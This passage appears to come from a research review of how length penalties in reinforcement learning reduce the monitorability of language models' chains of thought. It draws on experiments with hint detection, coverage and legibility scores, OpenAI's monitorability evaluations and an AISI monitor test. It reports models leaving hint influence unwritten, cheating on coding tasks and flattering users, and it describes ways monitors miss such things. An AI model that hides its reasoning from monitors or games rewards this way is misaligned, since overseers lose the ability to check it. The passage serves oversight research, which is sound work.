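Accuracy mostly held, so someone who checked only accuracy and length would have called the training a success. The hints also continued to influence answers, so the drop in detection can't be explained by models no longer following them.

A simpler explanation is that the monitor missed more because it had less to read. The experiment controls for this by deleting random sentences until the text is as short as the penalised model's. Random deletion is as likely to remove a revealing sentence as a filler sentence. If it cuts a chain of thought from 40 sentences to 20, and only one sentence reveals the hint, that sentence remains half the time. If three sentences reveal it, at least one remains in 88% of cases.

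The randomly cut text is a control that shows how much detection would fall from brevity alone. If the monitor does worse on the penalised model's text than on randomly cut text of the same length, the penalty has removed revealing sentences more often than others. This is a strict test, because random cuts also leave gaps in the argument that could confuse a monitor, whereas the penalised model writes connected text.

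The control doesn't rule out an effect of reinforcement learning itself. Measuring it would require a training run without the penalty. The effect could go in either direction. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that monitorability can rise early in training with verifiable rewards, but that the gain depends strongly on the training data.

### Missing steps in a larger model

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, with a length penalty and then measured the coverage and legibility of its chains of thought. They followed the MiMo-7B-RL rule, penalising length only on problems the model had mastered. GPT-5.6-Luna scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage and for legibility. The table gives the geometric mean of the two scores, followed by accuracy.

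| Benchmark | Original | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79, 50.4% | 3.62, 46.5% | 3.48, 44.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96, 78.6% | 3.91, 76.7% | 3.87, 75.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 3.87, 77.9% | 3.73, 60.8% | 3.63, 58.8% |

The scores fell on all three benchmarks and kept falling with more training. On GPQA Diamond, the gap to a perfect score grew from 0.21 to 0.52, although the changes look small on a four-point scale.

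Anwar and colleagues call the effect on accuracy slight, which is wrong for AIME, where the model lost 19 points. Part of the lower score on AIME may reflect worse reasoning rather than good reasoning left unwritten. The study also compares the trained model with the original model, not with randomly shortened text or a model trained for 200 steps without the penalty. It shows that this training reduced coverage and legibility as judged by a model, but not whether the model selectively left things out or just wrote less.

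In the same experiment, the researchers also used Du and colleagues' method to count consequential passages in responses to GPQA Diamond, a more direct check on whether the penalty removed only filler. The average response shrank from 71 sentences to 24. If most of the lost text had been filler, the share of passages that were consequential should have risen. It went from 29.0% to 26.4%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, so there is no sign that the penalty preferentially kept consequential passages.

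Anwar and colleagues then tried to restore what the penalty had removed. Their method rewards a chain of thought for making the model's own output predictable:

reward = (1 / output length) × [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average P(output | each reasoning in the group))]

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of three others sampled for the same prompt. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four, its own chain of thought does no more to predict it than the others do, and the reward is zero. A separate constraint discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, so it cannot easily raise the reward by using existing words with new, private meanings.

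On GPQA Diamond, the treatment recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered 24% and kept 73%. If these figures are right, a short chain of thought can be considerably more informative than the one a length penalty produces. But their size is uncertain, because an appendix table gives the treated model a score of 3.465 on GPQA Diamond, below the 3.480 reported before treatment. The two sets of scores were probably graded differently.

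### Longer reasoning without a penalty

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) provides the broadest evidence on length, covering 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can identify what changed the model's behaviour. Others use problems with only a few valid solution routes, and the monitor has to identify which one the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

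OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model at high reasoning effort could match the capability of a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power this takes a "monitorability tax".

These comparisons relate length to monitorability but don't isolate the effect of a length penalty. They vary reasoning effort, a setting that the user changes at generation time, so the same weights produce the short and long responses. A penalty changes the weights, and may change which sentences the model leaves out. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning time or tokens among the ways reinforcement learning could harm monitorability. In two of its own large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little.

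OpenAI also found that asking the model a follow-up question about its answer, then reading the new chain of thought, made monitoring more effective, especially at low effort. This might help with shortened reasoning. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and they come from its ordinary models rather than from models trained to be brief for this test.

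Some evidence goes against a simple link between length and monitorability. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times. When the number of passes rose from four to eight, changes in reasoning length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability (0.25 and 0.17 across 32 comparisons). This evidence is weak because length stayed fairly stable on most tasks, which left little variation to correlate.

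In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a monitor did worse when it had more text to read. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only a log of actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's documentation includes neither an explanation for the increase nor the number of logs compared. The reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for actions that looked suspicious by themselves. If so, removing text could sometimes improve detection.

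### Tight budgets and legible guesses

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the SPAR research programme, tested whether pressure to be brief would make a model compress its reasoning into shorthand that people could not read. The researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics problems with a reward adapted from L1-Exact.

They did not find a working shorthand. When the targets were a mixture of 10 and 500 tokens, the model used about 270 tokens on problems with a 10-token target and got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% of those with a 500-token target. When every problem had a 50-token target, the model eventually stopped doing useful calculation and adjusted its text to end at exactly 50 tokens. When the target fell gradually during training, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to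 47%. The text was not always coherent, but people could generally read it.

Other kinds of pressure did more harm to legibility. The nonsense described earlier in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's arithmetic appeared when the researchers sampled rollouts at a temperature of 1.5 and added a bonus for randomness. The researchers also rewarded drift from the reference model, which is usually penalised. With this reward, models often solved the problem legibly and then added a long string of junk characters. At a low temperature of 0.3, the same reward often left the text normal.

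The researchers conclude that token budgets may be a relatively safe way to put pressure on reasoning. Their results support this for legibility, since they varied the budget directly and found no hidden code. But they tested whether people could read the text, not whether a monitor could tell what had caused the answer. A model that guesses and writes 50 clear tokens passes the legibility test while revealing almost nothing about how it reached its answer. The SPAR result is therefore compatible with the falling detection rates in the July experiment.

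In some of these runs, the model planned its calculation in the chain of thought and carried it out in the final answer. This also happened in runs without a token budget, so the budget wasn't the cause. A monitor for such a model should read the answer as well as the reasoning.

### Artificial hints and small models

Hint tests are unusually difficult for a monitor. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 ethical dilemmas from the Scruples dataset, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. The cue reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. The cue had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. OpenAI likewise found very low monitorability on its Scruples evaluation, which tests for excessive agreement with the user.

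When a hint determines the answer, a length penalty can remove every sentence about the hint without reducing the model's accuracy. But when the model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, removing them lowers the reward. The fall in detection in the July experiment may therefore overstate how much detection would fall on tasks such as planning a long series of actions. It may be a reasonable estimate for biases and shortcuts, which can influence an answer without any written reasoning.

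Whether a hint's influence is detected also depends on the measure used. Exame describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a test for explicit mention passed other measures of faithfulness. A penalised model that stops naming the hint may still leave traces of it that a better monitor might find.

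It is harder to say how the results apply to the largest models. The 14-billion-parameter model lost more detection than the 4-billion one, but two models are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI points out that larger models can do more of their thinking in internal activations instead of in writing. A penalty could then remove more text before accuracy fell, making accuracy a weaker warning of lost detection. Models seem to be moving in that direction. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. The Russian business outlet Инк describes OpenAI research in which models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra increasingly solved hard problems without detailed intermediate steps.
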